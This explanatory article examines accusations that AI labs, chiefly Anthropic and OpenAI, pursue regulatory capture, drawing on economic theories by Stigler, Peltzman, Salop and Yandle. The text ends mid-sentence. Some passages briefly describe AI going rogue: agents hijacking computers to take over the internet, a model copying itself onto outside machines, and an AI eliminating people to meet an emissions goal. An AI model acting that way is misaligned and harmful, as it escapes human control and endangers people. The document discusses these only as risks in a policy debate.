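# Regulatory capture accusations against safety-focused AI labs and their allies

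## What the accusation says and who is involved

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. Since 2023, critics have accused leading AI companies and their allies of attempting it. The critics argue that these companies warn of an AI catastrophe to obtain rules that protect their own position. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", made the charge against Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, on 14 October 2025. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was answering Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had just shared an essay in which he called himself "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory (Lee,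 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

The incumbents, or established firms, in this dispute are the few companies that train frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. They warn of catastrophic risk, which is the risk of mass death or very large damage, for example from AI-aided weapons or from loss of control over AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents pursuing the wrong goals could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

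Under a licensing rule, a company needs a government's permission before it trains or releases a model. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. It matters in the United States because California and other states have passed AI safety laws while Congress is still debating its own. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer cannot recall the model afterwards, so a rule that holds developers responsible for what users do with a model would burden those who publish their weights most.

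### Three versions of the charge

People who talk of capture in AI do not all mean the same thing, and some of them mean nearly opposite things.

In the barrier version of the accusation, safety rules would shut out smaller or open-source rivals. Audits, licence applications and a compliance department may cost a start-up of twenty people almost as much as they cost a company with billions in revenue, and only the large company can easily pay. Economists call such a cost a barrier to entry. Sacks had this version in mind when, in the same post, he held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a rush of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

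The distraction version of the accusation comes mostly from AI ethics scholars. They argue that talk of extinction draws attention and legislation away from harms AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuses. Legislators have limited time, and a hearing on rogue superintelligence leaves less of it for biased hiring software. A company could gain from this distraction even if no rule about extinction ever passed.

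Critics who hold the weak-rules version think labs use their safety reputation to obtain soft rules and block stricter ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes catastrophic risk very seriously, argued along these lines after the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it asks for, and that Anthropic seemed "roughly fine" with a compromise he would now reject even on good terms. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, had replied that the draft put long-standing proposals into legislative language and left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law.

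Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, sees a similar pattern in California, where Anthropic "publicly opposed" the safety bill SB 1047 and later endorsed the far weaker SB 53. The word "opposed" oversimplifies Anthropic's position. The company asked for amendments in July 2024 and, after legislators made some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

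The three versions predict different conduct, so evidence for one can count against another. The barrier version predicts that labs will seek strict rules, with licences and costly tests, and resist exemptions for small developers. The weak-rules version predicts that they will seek soft rules, such as disclosure in place of permission, voluntary pledges, and a federal law that preempts tougher state laws. The distraction version concerns the subject of the rules more than their strictness. It predicts that labs will favour rules about what future models might do and show little interest in rules about what existing products do to job applicants or tenants.

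Anthropic's account of its record does not fit the barrier version well. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, which "are not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". Transparency laws are mild, and a firm that wanted to shut out competitors would have reason to ask for more. Someone who holds the weak-rules version would accept this description but doubt that stronger measures had seemed impossible. Five months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed much stricter rules through federal legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. Which version fits may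 therefore depend on the year as well as the company.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) distinguish two of these versions: entry-barrier capture, in which regulators favour incumbents over newcomers, and what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. They write that earlier scholars worried about entry barriers, while most of the alarm in recent decades has been about corrosive capture. One of their examples is preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

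The distraction version of the accusation has no exact counterpart in Carpenter and Moss's scheme. The closest is "cultural capture", the legal scholar James Kwak's term for influence that shapes the assumptions and vocabulary of the people who make the rules. Carpenter and Moss think cultural capture is plausible but hard to prove, and they ask for the same evidence of deliberate effort as in any other case.

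Sacks and Mowshowitz could both be right about Anthropic on a single rule, though their criticisms fit together awkwardly. A reporting duty might do little for safety and burden a newcomer but not a large lab that already meets it. A company might also want strict rules for its rivals' products and mild ones for its own. More often, the two critics are looking at different bills and comparing them with different alternatives.

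### The parties

Critics most often accuse OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. All three have warned of catastrophic risk, but they ask for different rules. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, that would test models before release, at first voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help Chinese developers build powerful open-weight models, but he did not call for a blanket ban. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported investment in open models and wanted the government to be able to slow AI development in an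 emergency.

Meta and other developers of open-weight models have a commercial stake on the other side, because licensing or strict liability could make it impractical to release weights openly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presents wide access to AI as a protection against control by a handful of companies and governments. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, argued that open models help American developers and cybersecurity defenders. The camps overlap more than the accusations suggest. Axios reported that Google and OpenAI signed a letter from Huang supporting open weights, as did Meta and Microsoft.

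Venture investors put money into start-ups, which any barrier to entry would hurt. Sacks is both a venture investor and a member of the government. AI ethics researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender study present harms and distrust the large companies, whether those companies talk about safety or openness.

The labs' allies include safety nonprofits, such as the Center for AI Safety, and their donors. Some nonprofits act as third-party evaluators, outside bodies that test a company's models or safety practices. Amodei named one of these, METR, as the kind of organisation that should have staff inside every frontier company. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks has questioned whether METR is independent. If rules came to depend on such organisations, the evaluators' funding and personal ties would be relevant to every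 version of the accusation.

Regulatory capture targets governments, but in this dispute a government is also an accuser. The Trump administration has attacked Anthropic for seeking regulation, while itself favouring very light rules. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a proposal, not yet enacted, that would preempt state AI laws and create no new regulators. On 29 September 2026, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as formalising self-regulation, though it calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight and leaves room for later laws. Someone who holds the weak-rules version of the accusation could object to the accord as readily as to anything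 Anthropic has drafted.

More people began making the accusation in September 2026. Amodei published his proposal to slow AI development on 12 September, and the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Some of the coordination Amodei wanted between competitors would need government support, because the law might otherwise forbid it. Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down but should stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

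Writers with very different politics from his reached similar conclusions. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in the left-leaning *New Republic*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for thinking that AI needs no regulation and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

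### Timeline

- 16 May 2023: Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models.
- 30 May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- 1–2 November 2023: The British government hosted the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park.
- 29 September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047.
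- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law on transparency about frontier models.
- 14 October 2025: Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture.
- 28 July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of frontier labs asked Washington to create international tools for slowing AI, Axios reported.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and rival labs endorsed a slower pace.
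- 29 September 2026: Six companies signed the White House accord.
- 16 October 2026: Politico published Anthropic's draft federal bill.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei published his principles for federal legislation, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.
- 1 December 2026: Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic.

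### Four questions inside one

Asking whether something is regulatory capture raises at least four questions: who benefits from a rule, what the companies intend, whether they influenced policy, and whether the public lost by it. Sacks's post answered all of them at once. A careful critic could easily agree with the accusation on only some of them.

Benefit is the easiest part of the accusation to show, but it is the weakest evidence of capture because almost any regulation leaves some firms better off than others. Carpenter and Moss therefore refuse to infer capture from benefit alone. An industry may gain from a rule by accident, or because a rule that serves the public also suits the industry. They also don't accept motive as a substitute for evidence of what firms did. They note that if neighbours hear a father and son quarrel days before the father's murder, the police have a suspect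 but no grounds for a conviction.

Commentators disagree most about Anthropic's intent, and several of the company's critics concede that its concern about safety is sincere. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also reported that Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, agreed that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried but called its mission hypocritical, because the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem while continuing to build AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

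How much sincerity matters depends on the definition of capture. Carpenter and Moss say capture requires an industry to "actively and knowingly" push regulation away from the public interest, which would exclude people who honestly believe in catastrophic risk. Under the looser definition at the start of this section, rules written by honest believers could still count as capture if they end up serving the companies that employ those believers.

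Anthropic's warnings to its investors are some evidence of sincerity, since investors cannot grant it favourable rules. Basu noted that the company's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But this evidence is thin, because companies list even remote dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Proving that a company influenced regulation takes more than proving that it meant to. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, because the industry could make use of it. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one man with a stake in the matter predicted, not what the commission went on to do. Sacks's claim that Anthropic was principally responsible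 for state AI laws also lacks proof of influence. Proving it would require tracing particular provisions to the company's lobbying and showing that legislators would not have passed them anyway.

The hardest question is whether the public lost, because the answer depends on how dangerous AI is. A licensing system that kept some start-ups out of the market might be justified if catastrophe is a serious possibility, but almost any harm it did would be a net loss if the danger is imaginary. Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to state a view of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, which in AI policy means taking a position on the risk.

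They also treat capture as a matter of degree, because an industry can weaken a rule and still leave the public better off than with no rule. Accusers who fear barriers usually compare a proposed rule with no rule at all, while those who fear weak rules compare it with a stricter one, so both groups can see the same bill as a loss.

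## How economists explain capture, and what it predicts for licensing AI models

The barrier version of the accusation comes from George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He explained rules that hurt the public as an exchange in which firms give political parties votes and money, and the parties supply the rules. The usual view was that such rules were a harm that came with pursuing some social goal, or occasionally a perversion of that goal. Scholars now closely identify the article with the idea of "regulatory capture", although the phrase does not appear in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

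### Why an industry would want regulation

Stigler asked why an industry with political power would seek a rule instead of cash. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, and by his figures the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion from the Treasury. But refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every new firm that entered the business, while control over entry keeps the gains among existing firms. He therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938. A licence is an especially strong barrier to entry because working without one is a crime.

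Stigler argued that voters put up with this because each of them loses little from any one rule, and learning about it would take more effort than the loss is worth. The firms have much more at stake. He also guessed that a concentrated industry can put more money into a campaign for legislation, since fewer firms can benefit without contributing. Frontier AI fits that description well because only a handful of companies train the models.

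Stigler also listed limits on what an industry can get, which complicate the barrier version. Small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. The government gave the smallest refiners oil quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, but gave the largest only 3.8 percent. Legal procedure also causes costly delays, and outsiders can influence the outcome. On this reasoning, a politically negotiated AI law would probably favour small developers in some way, even if the largest labs had asked for it.

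His statistical evidence did not fully support his thesis. His trucking data fit it fairly well. In the early 1930s, states tended to set lower weight limits for trucks where railways made short hauls and so were most threatened by trucking. He also tried to predict when states first licensed eleven occupations, but each occupation's size and concentration in cities explained between 1 and 33 percent of the variation. He admitted that these results were not robust. Fifty years after the article appeared, a critique in ProMarket listed overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

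Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, supplied part of what was missing in 1976. His regulator wants political support from consumers as well as firms. Call that support M, the price consumers pay p, and the industry's profit π. Support rises with profit and falls with price, so the regulator raises the price only until the support it loses among consumers equals the support it gains among firms:

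−M_p = M_π × dπ/dp

M_p and M_π are the changes in support when price or profit, respectively, rises by one unit. At the monopoly price, dπ/dp is zero, so a small price cut barely reduces the industry's profit but still pleases consumers. The regulator therefore sets the price below the monopoly level. Firms get some protection, but less than they want, and they get even less when voters become more attentive.

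Peltzman later observed that rules which do good on balance can still weaken competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large, established drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, and their compliance costs led many smaller banks to exit. A rule can therefore burden small firms and still serve the public, so critics who point to the burden have made only part of their case.

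### Raising rivals' costs

A company may even welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule also raises its competitors' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) contrasts this strategy with predatory pricing, a familiar worry in antitrust law, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Predatory pricing brings certain losses now for uncertain profits later. Raising competitors' costs is safer because they produce less, so the large firm can immediately charge more or sell more, and it gains even if none of them leaves the market. The paper gives the example of a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

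Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. A cost-raising rule pays for the dominant firm if it lifts the price the firm can charge, at its existing output, by more than it lifts the firm's own average cost. Formally:

ΔAC / ΔMC < 1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × ε_s))

Here ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, and ΔMC is the rise in the small firms' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. The dominant firm's market share is σ, while ε and ε_s measure how strongly demand and the small firms' supply respond to price. If ε is 1, ε_s is 2 and σ is one half (values invented for illustration), the right-hand side is one half. The rule is then profitable for the dominant firm if it raises that firm's average cost by less than half as much as it raises the small firms' marginal cost. With a market share of 80 percent, the right-hand side falls to about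 0.29 because there is less rival output to displace.

An AI licence would mostly impose a fixed cost, which a firm pays regardless of how many customers it serves. A small firm already in the market has no reason to produce less because of such a cost, but a new firm can decide to stay out. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, note that the older theoretical work concentrated on variable costs. Salop and Scheffman do mention that higher average costs can deter entry, but their formula doesn't include this effect.

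### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one AI company has a market to itself and makes a profit of 100. If a second company enters, competition will leave each with 40, before the newcomer pays a one-off entry cost of 35. A government then considers a safety rule that costs 10 to comply with.

| Rule | Entrant's profit if it enters | Does it enter? | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
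| No rule | 40 − 35 = 5 | Yes | 40 |
| Every firm pays 10 | 40 − 35 − 10 = −5 | No | 100 − 10 = 90 |
| Every firm pays 10 except the entrant | 40 − 35 = 5 | Yes | 40 − 10 = 30 |

Without the exemption, the incumbent gains 50 from the rule, even though it pays as much to comply as anyone else would. With the exemption, it loses 10. The safety duty is the same in both cases, so who gains depends on how the rule is designed. An incumbent that wanted to use safety law against newcomers would have to oppose exemptions for them. If it supported those exemptions, it would be giving up the profit it is supposed to be seeking under the barrier version.

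The size of the compliance cost also matters. A universal rule that cost 3 would leave the entrant with 2 and the incumbent with 37, so the entrant would still enter and both firms would be better off without the rule. The incumbent gains only if compliance costs more than 5, which keeps the entrant out, and less than 60, the point at which even a monopoly isn't worth the expense. A critic therefore has to show not only that a rule costs start-ups something, but that the cost exceeds the profit some real competitor would otherwise have made by entering.

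An exemption stops helping a firm that grows past the threshold. Suppose the newcomer can add 8 to its profit by training a larger model, but that model would cross the threshold and bring the compliance cost of 10. The newcomer will stay small, and the incumbent will never face it as a full-sized rival. If growth would add 20, the newcomer will grow and pay the 10. The worst case is an entrant that expects to earn its 40 only after crossing the threshold. Its investors will count the 10 from the start, again expect a loss of 5, and decide not to invest.

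The threshold can also catch firms that stay the same size. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that today's frontier soon becomes ordinary, so a fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He would rather regulate companies than models. Regulating companies helps when models change every week, but somebody still has to decide which companies count as frontier developers. Real compute thresholds and cost estimates vary considerably between bills, and the example doesn't show which side of the line any of them falls on.

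### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained why rules that benefit some businesses so often have a moral argument behind them. In 1976 he had joined a government council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics, but many of them already knew quite a bit. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules and were sometimes afraid that his office would succeed in eliminating them.

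Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" explanation takes its name from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because they sell illegal liquor when the legal shops are shut. The two groups need not conspire or even like each other. Yandle thought such efforts do best when they address a widespread public concern. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen later applied the phrase to people who warn about AI.

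The Baptists in the theory can be both sincere and right. A Sunday closing law might reduce drinking and enrich bootleggers at the same time. So identifying a company that would profit from an AI safety law doesn't settle whether the law is good. The roles are harder to assign in AI than in Yandle's story. Someone at a frontier lab may sincerely fear catastrophe and also own shares in the company, and opponents of a rule may have money at stake too.

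Yandle also suggested that regulators try to minimise their own costs, including the costs of making mistakes and of enforcement. Simple rules that apply to everyone help them do this, because such rules require fewer decisions and are easier to monitor. In the invented example, a uniform rule keeps the entrant out. A barrier could therefore arise because officials prefer simple rules, even if nobody lobbied for one.

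### Influence through information and outlook

In these theories, firms mostly get their way through money or votes. Much of the later work is about subtler influence. In *Regulatory Capture* (2006), Dal Bo reviewed the theory and evidence, with an emphasis on utilities such as electricity companies. He covered Stigler and Peltzman, then how firms influence officials who have discretion, including through the "revolving door" by which people move between agencies and the firms they regulate. He found little empirical evidence on the causes or consequences of capture. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Moss and Carpenter thought this was still broadly true in 2014, though becoming less so.

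Regulators often depend on companies for facts. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for cases in which interested parties gain control of a decision by flooding an agency with more material than it can process. Depending on companies for facts can also tilt an agency's decisions when nobody abuses that dependence. Moss and Carpenter describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on complex industries, where an agency that honestly pursues the public interest may still appear to favour business, because it needs specialised information that only business has. The public may do better with such an agency than with a ban or no regulation.

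Kwak's cultural capture goes further. Officials who have absorbed an industry's outlook think they serve the public best by advancing the industry's agenda. The economist Luigi Zingales applied a similar idea to the experts agencies rely on. If companies have influenced a whole profession, a regulator who consults outside experts from that profession may still hear the industry's opinion.

Cultural capture would explain how legislators could come to treat human extinction as the central problem in AI policy without anyone buying their votes. It could equally explain a government that adopted investors' view that regulating AI means losing the race to develop it. A critic who relies on cultural capture therefore needs some reason to think the shared belief is false, as well as evidence of how officials came to hold it.

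### What counts as proof

Stigler believed that one could infer a law's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss reject that inference. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They want a critic to give a testable account of the public interest, provide evidence of intent, and show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's. The critic should also show that the industry acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift. Engstrom (2013) adds that arguments about capture depend on what policy would have looked like otherwise, which is difficult to establish.

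A case from early radio shows how a plausible story can fail this test. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which limited the room for new stations. Moss and his co-author Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found essentially no evidence of the quiet pressure from existing stations that scholars commonly say was behind the decision. Existing stations did benefit, but apparently so did almost everyone else who had a view on the matter, including listeners and radio manufacturers, who had wanted the same decision because it kept costs down and reception clear.

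Carpenter and Moss's standard may be too demanding when companies leave few records of what they wanted. Carpenter and Moss concede that it will miss some real cases, but they accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common. The airline regulator that Stigler cited comes closest of any in the United States to meeting their standard, and they see reasons to doubt even that case.

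A rule may be worth keeping even if capture is proven. Moss and Carpenter judge this by subtracting the rule's ordinary costs and the damage done by capture from its benefits. If the result still justifies having the rule, capture is weak, and the sensible response is to reform the rule. If it doesn't, capture is strong, and the public would be better off without the rule or with a complete replacement.

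The same calculation shows why the two sides of the AI debate misunderstand each other. They can agree about capture and still disagree about licensing because they value the reduction in catastrophic risk differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both expect a licensing law to cost 40 and the labs' influence to do 30 worth of damage. Someone who values the risk reduction at 100 sees a net benefit of 30 and keeps the law, while someone who values it at 50 sees a net loss of 20 and scraps it.

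The same calculation applies to corrosive capture, although the usual remedy there is a stronger rule or a new agency. Moss and Carpenter link its rise to a change in the agencies themselves. Regulators of a single industry have become rarer, while health, safety and environmental agencies have grown, and many firms would prefer those agencies to do less. The judge and economist Richard Posner, who contributed to the same book, thinks the change is so great that the word "capture" is no longer useful, because firms now want to weaken regulation more than they want to control the regulator. Moss and Carpenter keep the word and broaden it. Without the broader meaning, the weak-rules version of the charge against AI labs would not count as an accusation of capture.

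### Applying the theories to a licence for frontier models

An agency like the one Altman described to the Senate in 2023 would go against the trend that Moss and Carpenter describe. It would regulate one industry and decide who may enter it, as the airline board did. Stigler built his theory for this setting, so the theory was a reasonable starting point for the critics who used it.

Fixed costs are already high at the frontier. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) found that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, where one firm can serve customers more cheaply than several, because training is very expensive and serving one more customer costs little. This weakens the barrier version in one respect, since a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford a licence application. The danger is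 greater if licensing also covers firms behind the frontier, where Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition. Those firms are likely to have thin profit margins, so a licensing rule could shut out many of them. The paper also named capture as a possible result of concentration, so firms may become powerful enough to shape the law in their favour even without a licensing rule.

Approval delays would add to the cost. Stigler cited a study that found gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state, because of federal reviews and the resulting delays. Delays would matter more for AI models, which go out of date quickly. A start-up with one product and a year's cash could fail while waiting for approval, whereas an established lab could keep selling its already approved model. But if only frontier models needed approval, the leading labs would face most of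 the delays, and developers a few months behind them would have a chance to catch up.

An agency might also approve established labs faster simply because it already knows their staff and earlier models and has less to find out. Moss and Carpenter cite earlier research by Carpenter, on settings such as drug approval, showing that large firms can enjoy an advantage without having captured the regulator. Licensing OpenAI faster than a newcomer would therefore be a reason to investigate, but not proof of capture.

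Dependence on company expertise seems the most likely problem. Ball writes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and he lists safety tasks for which only the developer of a frontier model could take primary responsibility. A licensing agency would have to learn what a dangerous model looks like partly from the companies that want licences. Moss and Carpenter's book suggests defences such as recruiting diverse and independent experts and assigning agency officials to argue the opposite case. Both would be harder in AI because the labs employ so many of the specialists.

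The agency would presumably hire some of those specialists, and some would later return to the labs. The usual fear is that an official who hopes for a job at a lab will go easy on it. Carpenter and Moss mention a member of the Federal Communications Commission who left in 2011 to become a vice-president at Comcast, a little over a year after a series of decisions that favoured the industry. They call capture in such cases plausible but unproven. Career incentives can also make officials stricter. Yandle noted that lawyers and economists will tend to bring enforcement cases if doing so can raise their lifetime earnings. A reputation as a formidable examiner might likewise make an AI official more employable.

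Two of Stigler's conditions make it less likely that an AI licence would protect incumbents from new competitors. He expected licensing to come late, or not at all, where those it would hurt can organise against it. AI licensing would face opposition from Meta, Nvidia and much of the venture capital business, which are very well organised. He also thought it impossible to regulate only one part of a market, because customers go elsewhere. An American licence could stop an American start-up from releasing a model, but it would do much less to restrict open-weight models from abroad.

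Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, is more confident that the old pattern will repeat. He argues that laws written for a particular technology entrench incumbents, because large technology companies have concentrated interests while the public's interests are diffuse. He would leave most AI disputes to general law on matters such as fraud and injury. His argument predicts who will have influence better than what they will use it for. A company with Google's influence might seek a licensing regime, a weak disclosure law, or no law at all, and concentrated interests would explain each of these equally well afterwards.

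The theories fit the AI case least well in the evidence they rely on. Stigler could count trucking licences over three decades and airlines over a similar span. When critics made most of their charges against the AI labs, no American or European agency had a record of licensing frontier models, so the critics had no refusals or approval times to examine. They were judging bills, speeches and testimony. Carpenter and Moss define capture as something that happens to regulation "in law or application", consistently or repeatedly, and a bill that never passed cannot meet that definition. Evidence about such a bill can show at most that a company attempted capture, and only if the bill's text and the company's lobbying both support that conclusion.

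## The charge from open-source researchers and investors since 2023

The barrier version of the charge gained force after Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency on 16 May 2023. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, recorded three requests. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licences. He wanted safety standards, including tests a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself onto outside computers. He also wanted independent experts to audit the results. When Senator Peter Welch compared the idea to licensing nuclear reactors, Altman called it "a great analogy".

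Altman also told the senators that the agency should license much more powerful future systems, not the models of 2023. He said a compute threshold would be the easiest way to draw the line, but he preferred to base it on what a model could do, such as help create new biological agents. Start-ups, independent researchers and open-source developers below the line would face lighter rules. "The regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google," he said. He added that one danger of regulation was imposing a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't.

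Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman and also favoured an agency and licensing, then named regulatory capture as another danger. He compared it to greenwashing, saying that little would really change except that the regulatory burden would keep out "the little players". Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed Altman's plan for a new agency and asked instead for rules on particular high-risk uses of AI.

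Altman's critics could more easily use his answer to Senator Cory Booker against him. Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to control AI, and Altman replied that only a small number would be able to build the most capable models. He saw dangers in that but also benefits, because fewer companies would need careful watching, though he added that consumers must have a choice.

Two weeks later, a one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 researchers, executives and others had signed it. The statement did not mention licensing, but Altman had signed it, and critics could easily read it as the justification for the agency he had just requested.

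### Andreessen, Ng and LeCun

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), responded a week after the statement with *Why AI Will Save the World*. Andreessen (2023) borrowed Yandle's terms, using "Baptists" for people who sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone and "bootleggers" for chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from competition by start-ups and open source. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right, and gave the example of the 2010 banking reform, after which the banks that were "too big to fail" grew much larger.

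Andreessen also wrote that people who receive salaries or grants to "foster AI panic" are probably bootleggers. But he accepted that attacking motives was not enough, and he argued against the risk itself. He wrote that AI is mathematics and code, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He asked what testable hypothesis people worried about AI had, and what would prove them wrong. He objected to government protection, not to big AI companies as such. According to The Decoder's summary of his plan, large companies and start-ups should both build AI aggressively, and open-source AI should spread without barriers.

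Andrew Ng made the charge to the *Australian Financial Review* at the end of October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit. Ng co-founded the AI research team Google Brain and had taught Altman at Stanford. He said some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) noted that he named no companies. He called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023).

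Ng was more careful in his own newsletter. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (Ng, 2023), he wrote that he did not doubt the sincerity of many people who worry about extinction. He blamed "some lobbyists for large companies" for the licensing proposals and said only that some of those companies would prefer not to compete with open source.

On 29 October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", according to the text DailyAI reproduced. He was addressing a fellow academic, whom he grouped with two other AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He accused the three of giving ammunition to people who lobbied for a ban on open research, but not of wanting capture themselves. He warned that if open-source AI disappeared, a few companies on the American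 West Coast and in China would control people's "entire digital diet".

Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The first signatories included Ng, LeCun, a partner at Andreessen's firm, executives of the French AI company Mistral, and scholars of AI's present harms, including Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji. The signatories admitted that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could protect society. They also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power. They accused no company of bad faith, which probably made it easier for such a mixed group to sign.

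### The argument in steps

Put together, the critics' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The risk that AI will cause human extinction is speculative.
2. Licensing would fall hardest on open-weight models.
3. The leading labs fear competition from open-weight models.
4. The labs' warnings therefore serve their interests, and that is why they give them.

Ng made the most specific case that the risk is speculative. In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he estimated the chance that a rogue AI would wipe out humanity within 100 years. He imagined an AI system that, when asked to reduce carbon emissions, decides to do it by eliminating people. He put the chance of a leading system going wrong in this way below 1 in 1,000. He gave less than 1 in 100 to the chance that other leading systems would fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and the same to the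 chance that it would gain the means to kill everyone. The product is:

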